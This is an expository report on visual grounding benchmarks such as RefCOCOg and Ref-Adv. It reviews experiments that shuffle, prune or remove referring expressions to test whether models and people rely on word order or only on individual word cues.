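# Word order and word cues in visual grounding benchmarks: what shuffled and rewritten referring expressions show

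## The grounding task and the question of word order

Visual grounding, also commonly called referring expression comprehension, is the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to. The phrase, called a referring expression, picks out one object, as "the cup on the saucer" does. The survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020) contrasts the task with ordinary object detection. A detector works from a fixed list of categories such as dog or car, whereas a grounding system receives its query only at test time, in free language, and often has to tell one cup from the other cups in the picture. *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes uses in robotics and photo editing, such as asking a robot for the beer on the top shelf of the fridge or replacing the third car behind the fence with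 a motorbike.

What a referring expression names depends on its syntax, the structure that determines which noun is the target and which word modifies which. English conveys syntax largely through word order, so "the third car behind the fence" and "the fence behind the third car" share all their words but name different things. But a system can often find the target without using syntax. If the picture contains only one red car, the words "red" and "car" are enough, wherever they appear in the phrase. A system that relies only on such words, called lexical cues, is taking a shortcut, because it gives right answers on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

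### Boxes and the overlap score

The model takes an image and a referring expression and outputs a bounding box, a rectangle around the target defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners. Scoring compares this box with one that a human annotator approved, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 80 × 80 = 6,400, the combined area rises to 13,600, and the IoU falls to 0.47.

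The usual threshold is 0.5, so the first prediction counts as correct and the second as wrong. Mao and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5, while *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also accepts exactly 0.5, but the difference hardly matters in practice. Accuracy at 0.5 is the share of items that pass. A box around the wrong cup nearly always fails, as it should, but so does a poorly fitted box around the right cup, and the score does not separate the two errors.

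### Choosing a box and writing one

Most systems up to 2020 chose a box from a list of candidate regions instead of predicting one directly. The model scores each candidate against the expression and returns the one with the highest score. Mao and colleagues considered training a model to predict the box directly, but took ranking as the simpler approach. The candidates come from either human annotations or an automatic detector, and the source affects accuracy considerably. *MAttNet* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports 78.12% accuracy on one standard test set with annotated boxes and 67.27% with detected ones. The expressions were the same in both runs, but the detector had missed or misplaced some of the objects.

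Annotated boxes suit a study of word order because they remove most of the localization error from the score. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) used them throughout *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, with an average of 8.2 boxes per image.

Current multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text, usually write the coordinates as text. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) names Kosmos-2 and MiniGPT-v2 as early models that treated box coordinates as special text tokens. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) explains that Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 for images of any size. A left edge at pixel 420 of an 840-pixel-wide image therefore becomes 500. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the prompt for these benchmarks inserts the expression into a request to locate every matching object and ends with "Report bbox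 coordinates in JSON format."

General-purpose models have become strong at visual grounding. In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 71.35% across 30 varied grounding benchmarks, close to the 72.42% of the model they built for grounding.

Older models could fail to answer in the required format, regardless of how well they understood the language. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes prompts that listed numbered boxes and asked for the index of the right one, and others that asked for coordinates. Models mostly gave no meaningful numbers in response to one coordinate prompt, and paraphrased the request in response to another. Such failures are not evidence about syntax. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have limited grounding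 ability, by printing numbered marks on the objects in the image and having the model name a number, which made the task a choice from a list again.

### RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg

The three standard benchmark datasets all use photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection, in which annotators had already outlined objects in 80 categories. *ReferItGame* (Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, 2014) introduced the game used to collect two of them, RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. One player sees an image with an object outlined and types an expression for it. The other sees the expression and the image without the outline, and clicks where the object seems to be. If the click lands on the object, both players score points and swap roles. The game is timed, so players write quickly and briefly.

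When no partner was online, a program did the clicking in the original game. It compared the new expression with earlier ones for the same object as bags of words, ignoring word order, and reused the click from the closest match. The designers found that this worked well for the expressions they were getting, which suggests that those expressions depended little on word order.

The organizers banned location words in RefCOCO+ to push players toward describing appearance. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) compares the resulting datasets with RefCOCOg, which Mao and colleagues collected without a game. Mao's team selected objects that filled at least 5% of the image and had between two and four instances of their category in it. One paid worker was encouraged to write a rich and natural description, which entered the dataset only after a different worker clicked on the right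 object.

| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Timed two-player game | Same game, location words banned | Separate writers and checkers, no timer |
| Images | 19,994 | 19,992 | 26,711 |
| Expressions | 142,209 | 141,564 | 104,560 |
| Average length in words | 3.61 | 3.53 | 8.43 |
| Distractors per image (validation and test parts) | 3.99 | 3.96 | 1.64 |
| Expression for the same giraffe | "giraffe on left" | "giraffe with lowered head" | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" |

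A distractor here is another object of the target's category in the same image; the counts are those of Dong and colleagues.

RefCOCOg looked like the dataset where syntax would matter. Its expressions are more than twice as long as those in the other two datasets, and many mention a second object and a relation to it. Every target appears with at least one other object of the same category, so the category noun alone cannot identify it. Mao and colleagues gave an example of what they hoped to test, in which their model found the horse for "a dark horse carrying a woman" and the woman for "a woman on the dark horse". They remarked that a method that averages word representations would most likely fail on this pair. Akula and colleagues chose RefCOCOg for similar reasons, and because people make up about 37% of its targets, compared with roughly half in the other two.

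The bottom rows of the table support the opposite conclusion. With 1.64 distractors per image, the typical choice is between two or three giraffes, and a long description contains many words that could each separate them, such as "scratching". Longer descriptions add relations, but they also add lexical cues, and the collection procedure did not require writers to leave out words that made the relations unnecessary.

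Scores on RefCOCOg come from two splits. The older one divides the data by object, so the same photograph can appear in both training and validation. The later one divides the data by image, and its test set has 9,602 expressions.

### One image, two expressions

Akula and colleagues print these two expressions for a single photograph:

- "The glass of water next to the saucer with the cup on it"
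- "The cup on the saucer, next to the glass of water"

One expression refers to the glass and the other to the cup, but both contain the nouns "glass", "water", "saucer" and "cup". The glass expression contains every word of the cup expression and adds only "with" and "it".

Suppose a word matcher gives each box one point for every noun that fits its contents. For the glass expression, the glass of water gets two points ("glass" and "water"), and the saucer and the cup get one each, so the matcher correctly returns the glass. The cup expression contains the same nouns, so the totals are the same and the matcher wrongly returns the glass again. Different weights might favour the cup, but the matcher would then return the cup for both expressions. As long as the score is a sum over words, and "with" and "it" contribute nothing, the matcher can be right on only one of the two.

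A system that uses syntax starts by finding the head noun, which the rest of the phrase modifies. In the glass expression, the head noun is "glass". "Next to the saucer" restricts which glass, and "with the cup on it" restricts which saucer. Working from the inside out, the system finds the cup, then the saucer under it, and returns the glass beside that saucer. In the cup expression, the head noun is "cup". The system finds the saucer and the glass of water, then returns the cup that is on the saucer and next to the glass.

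A system that looks for the object named by the first noun and ignores the rest would also get both of these right, provided the picture holds only one glass and one cup. This rule uses word order, but only minimally. Success on a pair like this therefore shows that the system does more than match words, but not that it worked through the relations.

The cup expression comes from Ref-Adv, a test set that Akula and colleagues made by having people rewrite existing expressions to refer to a different object. Dong and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated dataset of new expressions for images with close look-alikes, so scores on the two are not comparable. This report calls the rewritten set Ref-Adv (2020) and the look-alike set Ref-Adv (2026).

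### The systems under test

Three of the systems that recur in this literature are designed to break an expression into parts. Compositional Modular Networks (CMN), introduced by Hu, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) in *Modeling Relationships in Referential Expressions with Compositional Modular Networks*, learn to divide it into a subject, a relationship and an object. For each pair of boxes, the network adds up scores for how well one box fits the subject, how well the other fits the object, and how well their positions fit the relationship. It takes its answer from the pair with the highest total.

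*Using Syntax to Ground Referring Expressions in Natural Images* (Cirik, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Morency, 2018) goes further with GroundNet, which runs the expression through an external grammar parser and builds a network in the shape of the parse tree. One kind of unit locates each noun phrase, another applies each relation, and a third intersects the results. This is close to the inside-out procedure for the glass and the cup.

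MAttNet has separate modules for the target's appearance, its location and its relationship to other objects. It learns, without an external parser, which words to send to each module and how much weight to give each module for a given expression.

Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019) introduced ViLBERT, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind modern language models. It has one stream for words and one for image regions, with layers that pass information between them. They pretrained it on about 3.1 million captioned web images, then trained it further to score candidate boxes. ViLBERT has no component for parsing, but each word enters with a code for its position, so the model can use word order if training makes it useful.

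Today's multimodal language models are also transformers without an explicit parser, but much larger. Those that Dong and colleagues discuss, including the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3 families, reach about 90% or more on the three standard datasets. Unlike the older systems, they can also write out intermediate reasoning before they give a bounding box.

A model can have a module for relations and gain little from it. When Yu and colleagues added the relationship module to a version of MAttNet that already handled appearance and location, accuracy on the RefCOCOg test set rose from 74.46% to 74.56%. The GroundNet paper checked this more directly by labelling the supporting objects in a sample of RefCOCOg expressions, such as the saucer when the target is a cup on a saucer. CMN found the target 69.7% of the time but the supporting object only 11.1% of the time, so it often found the target without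 finding the supporting object. GroundNet, with the parser, found 60.6% of the supporting objects but did slightly worse on targets, at 65.7%.

### Three different claims

People often summarize results like these as showing that grounding models do not use syntax. That summary combines at least three claims, which need different evidence.

One claim is that the benchmark does not require syntax. This claim concerns the test items, and it holds to the extent that a procedure without access to word order can score nearly as well as one with it. Such a procedure might be a model trained on shuffled expressions or a person who reads them and clicks on an object. Neither result shows how an ordinary model reaches its answers, because a model could work out the full structure of every phrase even if doing so did not improve its score.

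Another claim is that a particular model does not use syntax on the benchmark. A natural test is to train the model on normal expressions and shuffle the words only at test time. If its answers stay the same, they did not depend on the order. If accuracy falls, the result is harder to interpret, because scrambled text is also unlike anything in the training data, and that difference alone could cause some of the drop.

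The strongest claim is that the model cannot use syntax. Supporting it requires test items whose correct answer depends on word order. Even if the model fails on these items, the same architecture might succeed after different training.

CMN shows why these are worth keeping apart. Hu and colleagues tested it on artificial images of coloured shapes with expressions like "the green square right of a red circle", arranged so that the subject alone never identified the target. CMN scored 99.99%, and a version without the relationship module scored 46.27%. The expressions followed a rigid template, so the syntax was simple, but CMN can clearly tell a subject from an object when the task requires it. Yet when Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, trained and tested CMN on shuffled RefCOCOg expressions, it lost little accuracy. They concluded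 that such models do not depend strongly on syntactic structure. Because they retrained the model on shuffled text, though, the result is mainly evidence about RefCOCOg. It shows that CMN can do almost as well on that dataset without word order, but not whether CMN uses word order when trained on normal expressions.

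## Taking away word order, words or the whole expression

Cirik and colleagues removed word order, then most of the words, and finally the whole expression, and measured the remaining accuracy each time. CMN lost little accuracy when they shuffled the expressions. Two later groups ran similar tests on newer systems, some of which lost considerably more.

### Retraining on altered expressions

The experiments used CMN and an earlier system, LSTM+CNN-MIL, which Nagaraja, Morariu and Davis introduced in 2016. LSTM+CNN-MIL scores pairs of boxes, treating one as the target and the other as a supporting object, and returns the target from the highest-scoring pair. Like CMN, it can therefore use relations between objects. Both systems process the expression with an LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in words one after another, so they could also have learned to use word order.

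For each experiment, Cirik and colleagues altered every training and test expression in RefCOCOg in the same way, then trained each system from scratch. The systems chose among annotated boxes.

| Text in training and testing | CMN | LSTM+CNN-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| All words, normal order | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| All words, shuffled | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% | 59.7% |
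| Adjectives only | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| No text | 41.1% | not run |

Shuffling lowered CMN's score by 3.0 points and LSTM+CNN-MIL's by 5.4. Even these drops may be slightly too large, because the researchers reused the training settings that had worked best on normal expressions and did not tune them for shuffled text.

Keeping only the nouns and adjectives lowered accuracy even less, by 1.8 and 4.0 points. This removes the verbs and prepositions that usually express relations, so "a dark horse carrying a woman" becomes "dark horse woman". Cirik and colleagues took this as a sign that the two systems' accuracy may not come from how they model relations.

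The result with only nouns and adjectives is weaker evidence than it looks, because those words keep their order. The contrasting phrase "a woman on the dark horse" becomes "woman dark horse", and a system that goes by the first noun could still tell the two phrases apart. Shuffling destroys the order but leaves "carrying" and "on" in the text. No run removed both the order and these words, so the table has no score for unordered nouns and adjectives alone.

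Both systems did slightly better with only the nouns and adjectives, in their original order, than with all the words in random order. The gaps are just 1.2 and 1.4 points, and the standard error of a single score is about half a point with 9,602 test expressions. But the same gap appears in all four systems that Akula's group tested later. Either the order of the content words helps a little, or misplaced prepositions hurt somewhat.

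### What the image gives away

With no text, CMN still ranked the right box first for 41.1% of the items, about twice the 20.4% expected by chance. (Chance is higher than 12%, or 1 in 8.2, the average number of boxes per image in RefCOCOg's test set, because some images have only two or three boxes.) Cirik and colleagues also found that the target was among the image-only CMN's two highest-ranked boxes for 73.1% of the items, against 40.3% by chance. They point out that this is better than the full CMN's 70.5%, but that figure allows the full CMN only one guess, and with two it reached 92.6%.

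This bias probably comes from Mao and colleagues' rule that a target must share the image with other objects of its type. Many kinds of object rarely do, and Cirik and colleagues found that 43 of 90 categories supplied a target in less than 1% of their appearances. Their example is an image with a bench, a backpack and several suitcases. Only the suitcases meet the rule, so a model that has learned which objects tend to be targets can rule out the bench and the backpack without reading the expression.

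To test how well elimination alone would work, the researchers built two small networks called Neural Sieves. Sieve I does not receive the expression as input. It scores each box separately from its visual features, position and size, so it cannot use the number of suitcases in the image and has to rely on what targets usually look like. Sieve II does receive the expression, but it learns only to predict whether each remaining box holds an object of the target's category, not to tell one suitcase from another.

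| | Target ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve I | 40.1% | 71.2% | 86.6% |
| Sieves I and II | 48.8% | 84.2% | 95.3% |
| Full CMN | 70.5% | 92.6% | 97.9% |

Cirik and colleagues were surprised that such simple networks could narrow the choice to two boxes so often, and suggested that this might help explain the high scores of more complex models. It explains part of those scores, but even a perfect category detector would typically leave two or three candidates. The sieves trail the full CMN by 21.7 points on first guesses. Most of that gap must come from CMN using more of the expression than the target's category. Shuffling lowered CMN's score by only 3.0 points, so most of what it used was probably individual words.

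### Shuffling only at test time

Retraining did not settle whether CMN uses word order when it has learned from normal expressions. In an appendix, Akula and colleagues tested this by training four systems on normal RefCOCOg text and altering only the test expressions.

| System | Normal | Shuffled | Nouns and adjectives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 69.4% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| GroundNet | 65.8% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
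| MAttNet | 78.5% | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| ViLBERT | 83.6% | 71.4% | 73.6% |

A CMN trained on normal expressions lost 3.0 points when tested on shuffled ones, the same as a CMN trained only on shuffled expressions. MAttNet lost 3.2 points. This is direct evidence that most of the two systems' accuracy on RefCOCOg did not depend on word order, even though both have relation modules.

GroundNet lost 8.2 points when the words were shuffled but only 3.0 when it received just the nouns and adjectives in their original order. This fits its design, because the parser it relies on will usually return the wrong tree for scrambled words. GroundNet therefore depends on structure, but it still had the lowest score of the four systems on normal text.

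ViLBERT's result is harder to interpret. It lost 12.2 points when the words were shuffled, the most of any system, yet Akula and colleagues describe it in the same table as "relatively more robust". They seem to mean that it is more sensitive to structure, since it was the least robust to shuffling in the usual sense. But ViLBERT also lost 10.0 points when given only the nouns and adjectives in their original order, so most of a loss this large can occur without any reordering. ViLBERT may make good use of prepositions and verbs, or it may handle any text badly that differs from the fluent captions and expressions it trained on. Its loss from shuffling was about twice as large on expressions that people also failed to resolve from shuffled words, which suggests that missing structure accounts for at least some of the loss.

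The two designs measure different things. A score after retraining is a lower bound on the best score possible on the benchmark without word order, since a better system might score higher. It does not describe the system trained on normal text.

A small loss at test time is evidence about the benchmark as well as the system, because if a system scores nearly as well without access to word order, the benchmark hardly requires it. A large loss leaves it partly unclear how much either one depends on word order. If Akula and colleagues had also retrained ViLBERT on shuffled expressions, it might have recovered most of the 12.2 points, which would have meant that the loss came mainly from unfamiliar text.

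MAttNet scored 75.3% on shuffled expressions, and the best score in the table on normal expressions was ViLBERT's 83.6%. Word order was therefore necessary for at most 8.3 points of ViLBERT's score.

All of these losses are net figures. If shuffling spoiled 8% of CMN's answers and corrected another 5%, accuracy would fall by the same 3 points as if it had spoiled 3% and corrected none. Counting the answers that depended on word order would require comparing the boxes chosen for each item before and after shuffling.

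### The same removals on multimodal language models

Dong and colleagues ran these tests on two multimodal language models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL-3-14B. They changed only the prompts and trained neither model, so their experiments use the test-time design. The models had to produce bounding boxes instead of choosing from a list.

In one test, the researchers replaced every expression with "the one". In another, they put the words in random order, turning "a red ball with yellow stripes" into "with yellow red ball stripes a". In a third, they had a text-only language model list the descriptors in each expression, delete one at random and rewrite the rest as a normal phrase. The next paragraphs explain how the last column of the table is calculated from the scores on these tests.

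| Model and dataset | "The one" | Shuffled | One descriptor deleted | Normal | Language gain kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCO | 35.1% | 82.8% | 88.0% | 92.7% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCO+ | 39.4% | 78.2% | 83.6% | 88.9% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, RefCOCOg | 38.3% | 75.3% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Ref-Adv (2026) | 21.4% | 41.5% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 54% |
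| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCO | 35.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 87% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCO+ | 38.0% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 87.6% | 87% |
| InternVL-3-14B, RefCOCOg | 38.2% | 74.9% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 73% |
| InternVL-3-14B, Ref-Adv (2026) | 22.8% | 38.6% | 45.2% | 52.3% | 54% |

The image bias seen in the systems of 2018 persists in newer ones. On RefCOCOg, replacing the expression with "the one" still gave about 38% accuracy, close to the 41.1% of the image-only CMN, which was trained to work from the image alone and chose from a list of boxes. Dong and colleagues suspect that models pick up regularities when their training data and the benchmark come from the same source. Accuracy was lower on Ref-Adv (2026), at 21% to 23%. The number of distractors cannot explain this by itself, because RefCOCO has just as many on average. Target size may contribute, since a model that receives no description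 will probably box something prominent. Some targets in Ref-Adv (2026) have the area of a square only 30 pixels wide, while the smallest in RefCOCOg has the area of a square 83 pixels wide.

Newer models lose about 14 points on RefCOCOg when the words are shuffled, compared with 3 for CMN and MAttNet. Dong and colleagues argue from the shuffling results that Ref-Adv (2026) requires real understanding of the text. But the raw losses on Ref-Adv (2026) were only slightly larger than those on RefCOCOg. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 14.6 points on RefCOCOg and 16.8 on Ref-Adv (2026), and InternVL-3-14B lost 13.6 and 13.7.

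The comparison is misleading because the model had much less to lose on Ref-Adv (2026). A fairer one first subtracts what the model can do with "the one", which leaves the gain from language:

share kept = (shuffled − "the one") / (normal − "the one")

On RefCOCOg, normal expressions raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 38.3% to 89.9%, a gain of 51.6 points. Shuffled expressions raised it to 75.3%, a gain of 37.0 points, or about 72% of the gain with normal expressions. On Ref-Adv (2026), the gain was 36.9 points with normal expressions and 20.1 with shuffled ones, or about 54% as much. Shuffling therefore removed a similar number of points on both benchmarks (14.6 and 16.8), but a clearly larger share of the gain on Ref-Adv (2026). InternVL-3-14B shows almost the same contrast. This supports the claim that Ref-Adv (2026) depends more on word order, although shuffled words still provide more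 than half of the gain.

Part of this contrast may come from a difference in prompting. The normal scores on Ref-Adv (2026) match those that Dong and colleagues report elsewhere for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They do not say whether the models also reasoned over the shuffled expressions. Without chain of thought, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.1% on normal text. If that is the right comparison, the raw loss falls to 12.6 points, less than on RefCOCOg, and the share kept rises to 61%. In the adjusted figures, shuffling would still lower performance more on Ref-Adv than on RefCOCOg.

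The same calculation for the retrained CMN of 2018 gives 26.4 / 29.4, or about 90%. Current models therefore lose more of their gain on RefCOCOg than CMN did. They may use word order more, having learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, and they may also be more easily disturbed by text that no one would write.

The RefCOCO scores suggest that some of the loss comes from the oddness of shuffled text. RefCOCO expressions average 3.6 words, and shuffling "giraffe on left" hardly obscures its meaning, yet the two models lost 9.9 and 7.3 points there. If odd text caused all of that loss and had a similar effect on RefCOCOg, syntax would account for only about 5 or 6 of the 14 points lost on RefCOCOg. This estimate is rough because some short expressions do depend on order and longer ones are stranger when shuffled. A model can also try to restore the word order before it answers, in which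 case the loss would understate how much order matters.

The shuffled scores are easier to use as evidence about the benchmark. A model can get at least 75% of RefCOCOg right when the words are in random order, even without training on such text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 75.3% on shuffled expressions, the same as MAttNet in 2020, though MAttNet was given annotated boxes. On normal expressions, the two systems' scores differ by 11 points.

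Both models date from early 2025. Dong and colleagues also evaluated the newer Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 families on part of Ref-Adv (2026), but did not repeat the shuffling with them.

### One descriptor fewer

Deleting a descriptor tests for redundancy without giving the model odd text, because the remaining phrase is still fluent. If a model finds the right man just as often when "tall" is removed from "the tall man in the red shirt", it can succeed without checking the whole expression.

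On the three older datasets, one deletion lowered scores by 4.6 to 5.3 points. On Ref-Adv (2026), it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by 6.4 points and InternVL-3-14B's by 7.1. Dong and colleagues conclude that their benchmark has far fewer shortcuts of this kind. The difference is indeed larger when measured as a share of the gain from language, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost about 9% of that gain on RefCOCOg and 17% on Ref-Adv (2026).

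But the loss on Ref-Adv (2026) is much smaller than its design suggests. Its expressions were meant to contain no more information than necessary. If every descriptor were necessary, deleting one would leave at least two objects that fit, and a model guessing between them would keep at most about half of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B would then fall from 58.3% to around 29%, but it fell only to 51.9%.

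Most correct answers on Ref-Adv (2026) stayed correct after a descriptor that was supposed to be essential was deleted. The instructions for generating the expressions partly explain this. They allowed a phrase to state what is true of the target and also deny what is true of its look-alike, as in "the one sitting rather than standing". Either half is enough to identify the target, so deleting one changes nothing. A model may also favour the target for visual reasons when the text no longer decides between two objects.

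### Related tests from 2026

In *From What to Which*, Corradini, Gallegati and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL, which accuracy after shuffling does not reveal. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small additional network, called a probe, to turn the model's internal state at each word into a map of the image. They then measured how much of each map fell on the target with normal RefCOCO expressions, with the words in five random orders, and with each word on its own.

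| Type of word | Shuffled | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spatial words, such as "left" | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Attributes, such as "yellow" | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Function words | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Each figure is the share of the original signal that a type of word kept, divided by the share that nouns kept. Function words such as "the" and "on" lost 40% relative to nouns when they stood alone, but only 6% when the other words were present in random order. What the model stores at these words therefore seems to depend much more on which other words are nearby than on their order.

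One would expect this pattern from a model that grounds RefCOCO expressions largely by their vocabulary. But nouns are fixed at 1.00 in both columns, so the columns would not show any damage that shuffling did to all words equally. The maps also don't show whether the model would still have drawn the right box.

Some papers use "shuffle" for a different experiment. Tomar (2026), in *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?*, trained small networks to locate objects from the output of SigLIP2, a fixed image and text encoder. Tomar's text shuffle keeps the words of each expression in order but pairs the image with another item's expression. This lowered accuracy on RefCOCOg by about 22 points, while pairing the expression with the wrong image lowered it by almost 49. The drop from the text shuffle shows that the networks use the text but not that they use its syntax, so the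 experiment is closer to the test with "the one" than to any test of word order.

*InstanceBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar check on a harder dataset, where every image has at least four objects of the target's category. The systems mark the target's exact pixels instead of drawing a box, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas. Replacing each expression with the bare category name lowered the scores of four recent systems by 37 to 45 points, from starting scores of roughly 59 to 70. On RefCOCOg, CMN had lost only 6.3 points when it was left with nouns. Those nouns included the names of other objects as well as the target's, but the difference also reflects how little a category name helps when four or more objects share it.

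Li and colleagues then swapped expressions within an image, so that a system received the description of a different object from the same category. Between 90% and 94% of the predictions moved toward the newly described object. These systems clearly respond to language, even when the category stays the same. But descriptions of two people in a photograph usually contain different words, and a system that only matched words would also change its prediction to the other person.

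## What people and language models recover from shuffled words

A model that still finds the right object when the words of a referring expression are shuffled may be ignoring syntax, or it may be doing what a person would do with the same shuffled words. Akula and colleagues measured how well people find the object from shuffled expressions and used the results to divide the RefCOCOg test set into two parts.

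### The human study

The words in each of the 9,602 test expressions were shuffled, and each shuffled expression was shown to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The workers saw the image with boxes already drawn around the objects and picked the box they thought the expression referred to. An expression counted as solved when at least three of the five workers picked the right box.

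People solved 83.7% of the shuffled expressions, almost exactly ViLBERT's score on normal ones. The 8,034 expressions they solved make up Ref-Easy, and the other 1,568 make up Ref-Hard. Ref-Hard expressions are longer (10.2 words on average, against 8.0) and refer to a person less often (21%, against 37%). Guessing may explain the second difference. If scrambled words mention a man and an umbrella, the phrase is probably about the man, so a worker who always picks the person will usually be right.

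The voting rule puts some items in the wrong part. If the shuffled words narrow the choice to two boxes and each of the five workers then guesses, at least three will be right half the time, so half of these items end up in Ref-Easy although the words did not settle the answer. With three boxes left, about 21% do. If every item in Ref-Hard were a guess between two boxes, Ref-Easy would contain about as many such items, and order would matter for a third of RefCOCOg instead of a sixth. A third is not a reliable estimate, because real workers share preferences and do not guess independently. But people answered 83.7% of the items correctly, and the words alone probably decide a smaller share.

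Both Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard contain items that show the noise. One expression in Ref-Easy is the single word "Bus", which shuffling cannot change. Ref-Hard contains "A giraffe eating leaves off the tree". Most of the workers missed its target, but probably not because the word order was lost, since only the giraffe in that phrase could be doing the eating.

People might also fail on a shuffled expression because the original was bad. To check, Akula and colleagues drew 100 expressions each from Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard and showed each one in normal order to three workers. At least two workers answered correctly for 98% of the Ref-Easy sample and 95% of the Ref-Hard sample. So Ref-Hard does not consist mainly of ambiguous descriptions or misplaced boxes, though with a sample of 100, as much as a tenth of it could still be faulty. The check does not explain why people failed on sound expressions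 once the words were shuffled. Some phrases have two sensible arrangements that name different objects. Others have only one, but finding it takes patience when there are ten or more words, and the workers were paid per task, so they may have hurried.

### Order that nobody needs and order that a reader can rebuild

Akula and colleagues conclude that for 83.7% of the test set "words are enough to identify the target object, the word order doesn't matter". Allowing for lucky votes, the experiment shows that the words are enough, but not that their order doesn't matter, because people can identify the target from shuffled words for two different reasons.

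If a picture has one blue snowboard, a reader can identify it from the words of "A blue snowboard", a Ref-Easy expression, in any order. Another Ref-Easy expression describes a dining table with cake and drinks. Its words name three kinds of thing, and a procedure that only matches words cannot determine whether the target is the table or the cake. A person can infer that it is the table, because tables hold cakes and people say "a table with cake" far more readily than "a cake with a table". The reader rebuilds the phrase and then understands it in the ordinary way, and so still relies on syntax, applied to a word order that the reader supplied.

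Even the pair that Mao and colleagues offered as a test of structure, "a dark horse carrying a woman" and "a woman on the dark horse", is easy to rebuild from shuffled words. A person would get both right because they know that women ride horses and not the reverse.

In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took clauses from real English text, reduced each clause to a verb and two nouns, put the nouns in random order, and asked people which noun was doing the action. For "chewed bone dog", the answer is the dog. Across four experiments with 329 participants after exclusions, people were right about 89% of the time. Russian speakers were right 87% of the time with the case endings removed.

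Mahowald and colleagues infer that English needs word order to mark the doer in at most 10–15% of such clauses. That may be too low, because with only two nouns a blind guess is right half the time. If a clause counts as clearly settled by its words only when more than 90% of participants answered correctly, about 70% of clauses qualify. The pattern of errors is more informative than the average. People did best when a living thing acted on an object, as in "guys cooked food", and worst when an object acted on a living thing. Clauses with two living things were also hard, because "Petrarch meets Laura" makes as much sense as "Laura meets Petrarch".

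RefCOCOg also has reversible phrases. "The blue bike behind the red car" is in Ref-Hard, and the same words in another order could just as well describe the car. The picture is of only limited help in deciding which is meant, because it shows both the bike and the car.

The 83.7% can also be read as benign, since speakers routinely say more than a listener needs. Mahowald and colleagues list possible reasons: redundancy protects a message against noise, it may make a language easier to learn, and a grammar that can express surprising things will be redundant whenever someone says something ordinary. If a RefCOCOg writer mentions a horse's colour, its rider and the fence behind it, and the colour is enough to identify the horse, a listener who relies on the colour has not made a mistake, and it is sensible for a model to do the same on that item. This becomes a problem when someone reads the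 benchmark score as a measure of syntax, or when a model keeps relying on individual words when they are misleading.

### ViLBERT's losses on the two parts

People don't need the original word order for most of Ref-Easy, so the split can help interpret ViLBERT's large overall loss from shuffling. Akula and colleagues (2020) repeated their test-time alterations on samples of 1,500 expressions from each part of the split and 1,500 from their rewritten set, Ref-Adv.

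| Source of expressions | Normal | Shuffled | Loss from shuffling | Nouns and adjectives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Easy | 86.4% | 75.1% | 11.3 | 76.0% |
| Ref-Hard | 72.7% | 51.1% | 21.6 | 56.6% |
| Ref-Adv (2020) | 71.1% | 50.2% | 20.9 | 57.4% |

On Ref-Easy, the shuffled words are usually still enough to identify the target, so the 11.3-point drop roughly estimates the harm from odd text alone. If odd text does the same harm on Ref-Hard, the loss of structure accounts for the remaining 21.6 − 11.3 = 10.3 points of the drop there.

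This subtraction assumes, among other things, that ViLBERT made no use of word order on Ref-Easy. People can manage without the order or rebuild it, but that does not mean ViLBERT can. If some of the 11.3 points came from lost structure, the estimate of 10.3 is too low. However, Ref-Hard expressions are about two words longer, and scrambling may disrupt longer expressions more, which would make 10.3 too high.

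The estimated effect of structure also depends on whether the harm from shuffling is measured in points or as a proportion. Shuffling the words reduced ViLBERT's correct answers on Ref-Easy by 13%. The same proportion on Ref-Hard would be 9.5 points, leaving about 12 points attributable to structure. Sampling adds a standard error of around 2 points. These uncertainties limit the estimate to roughly 10 points, give or take several.

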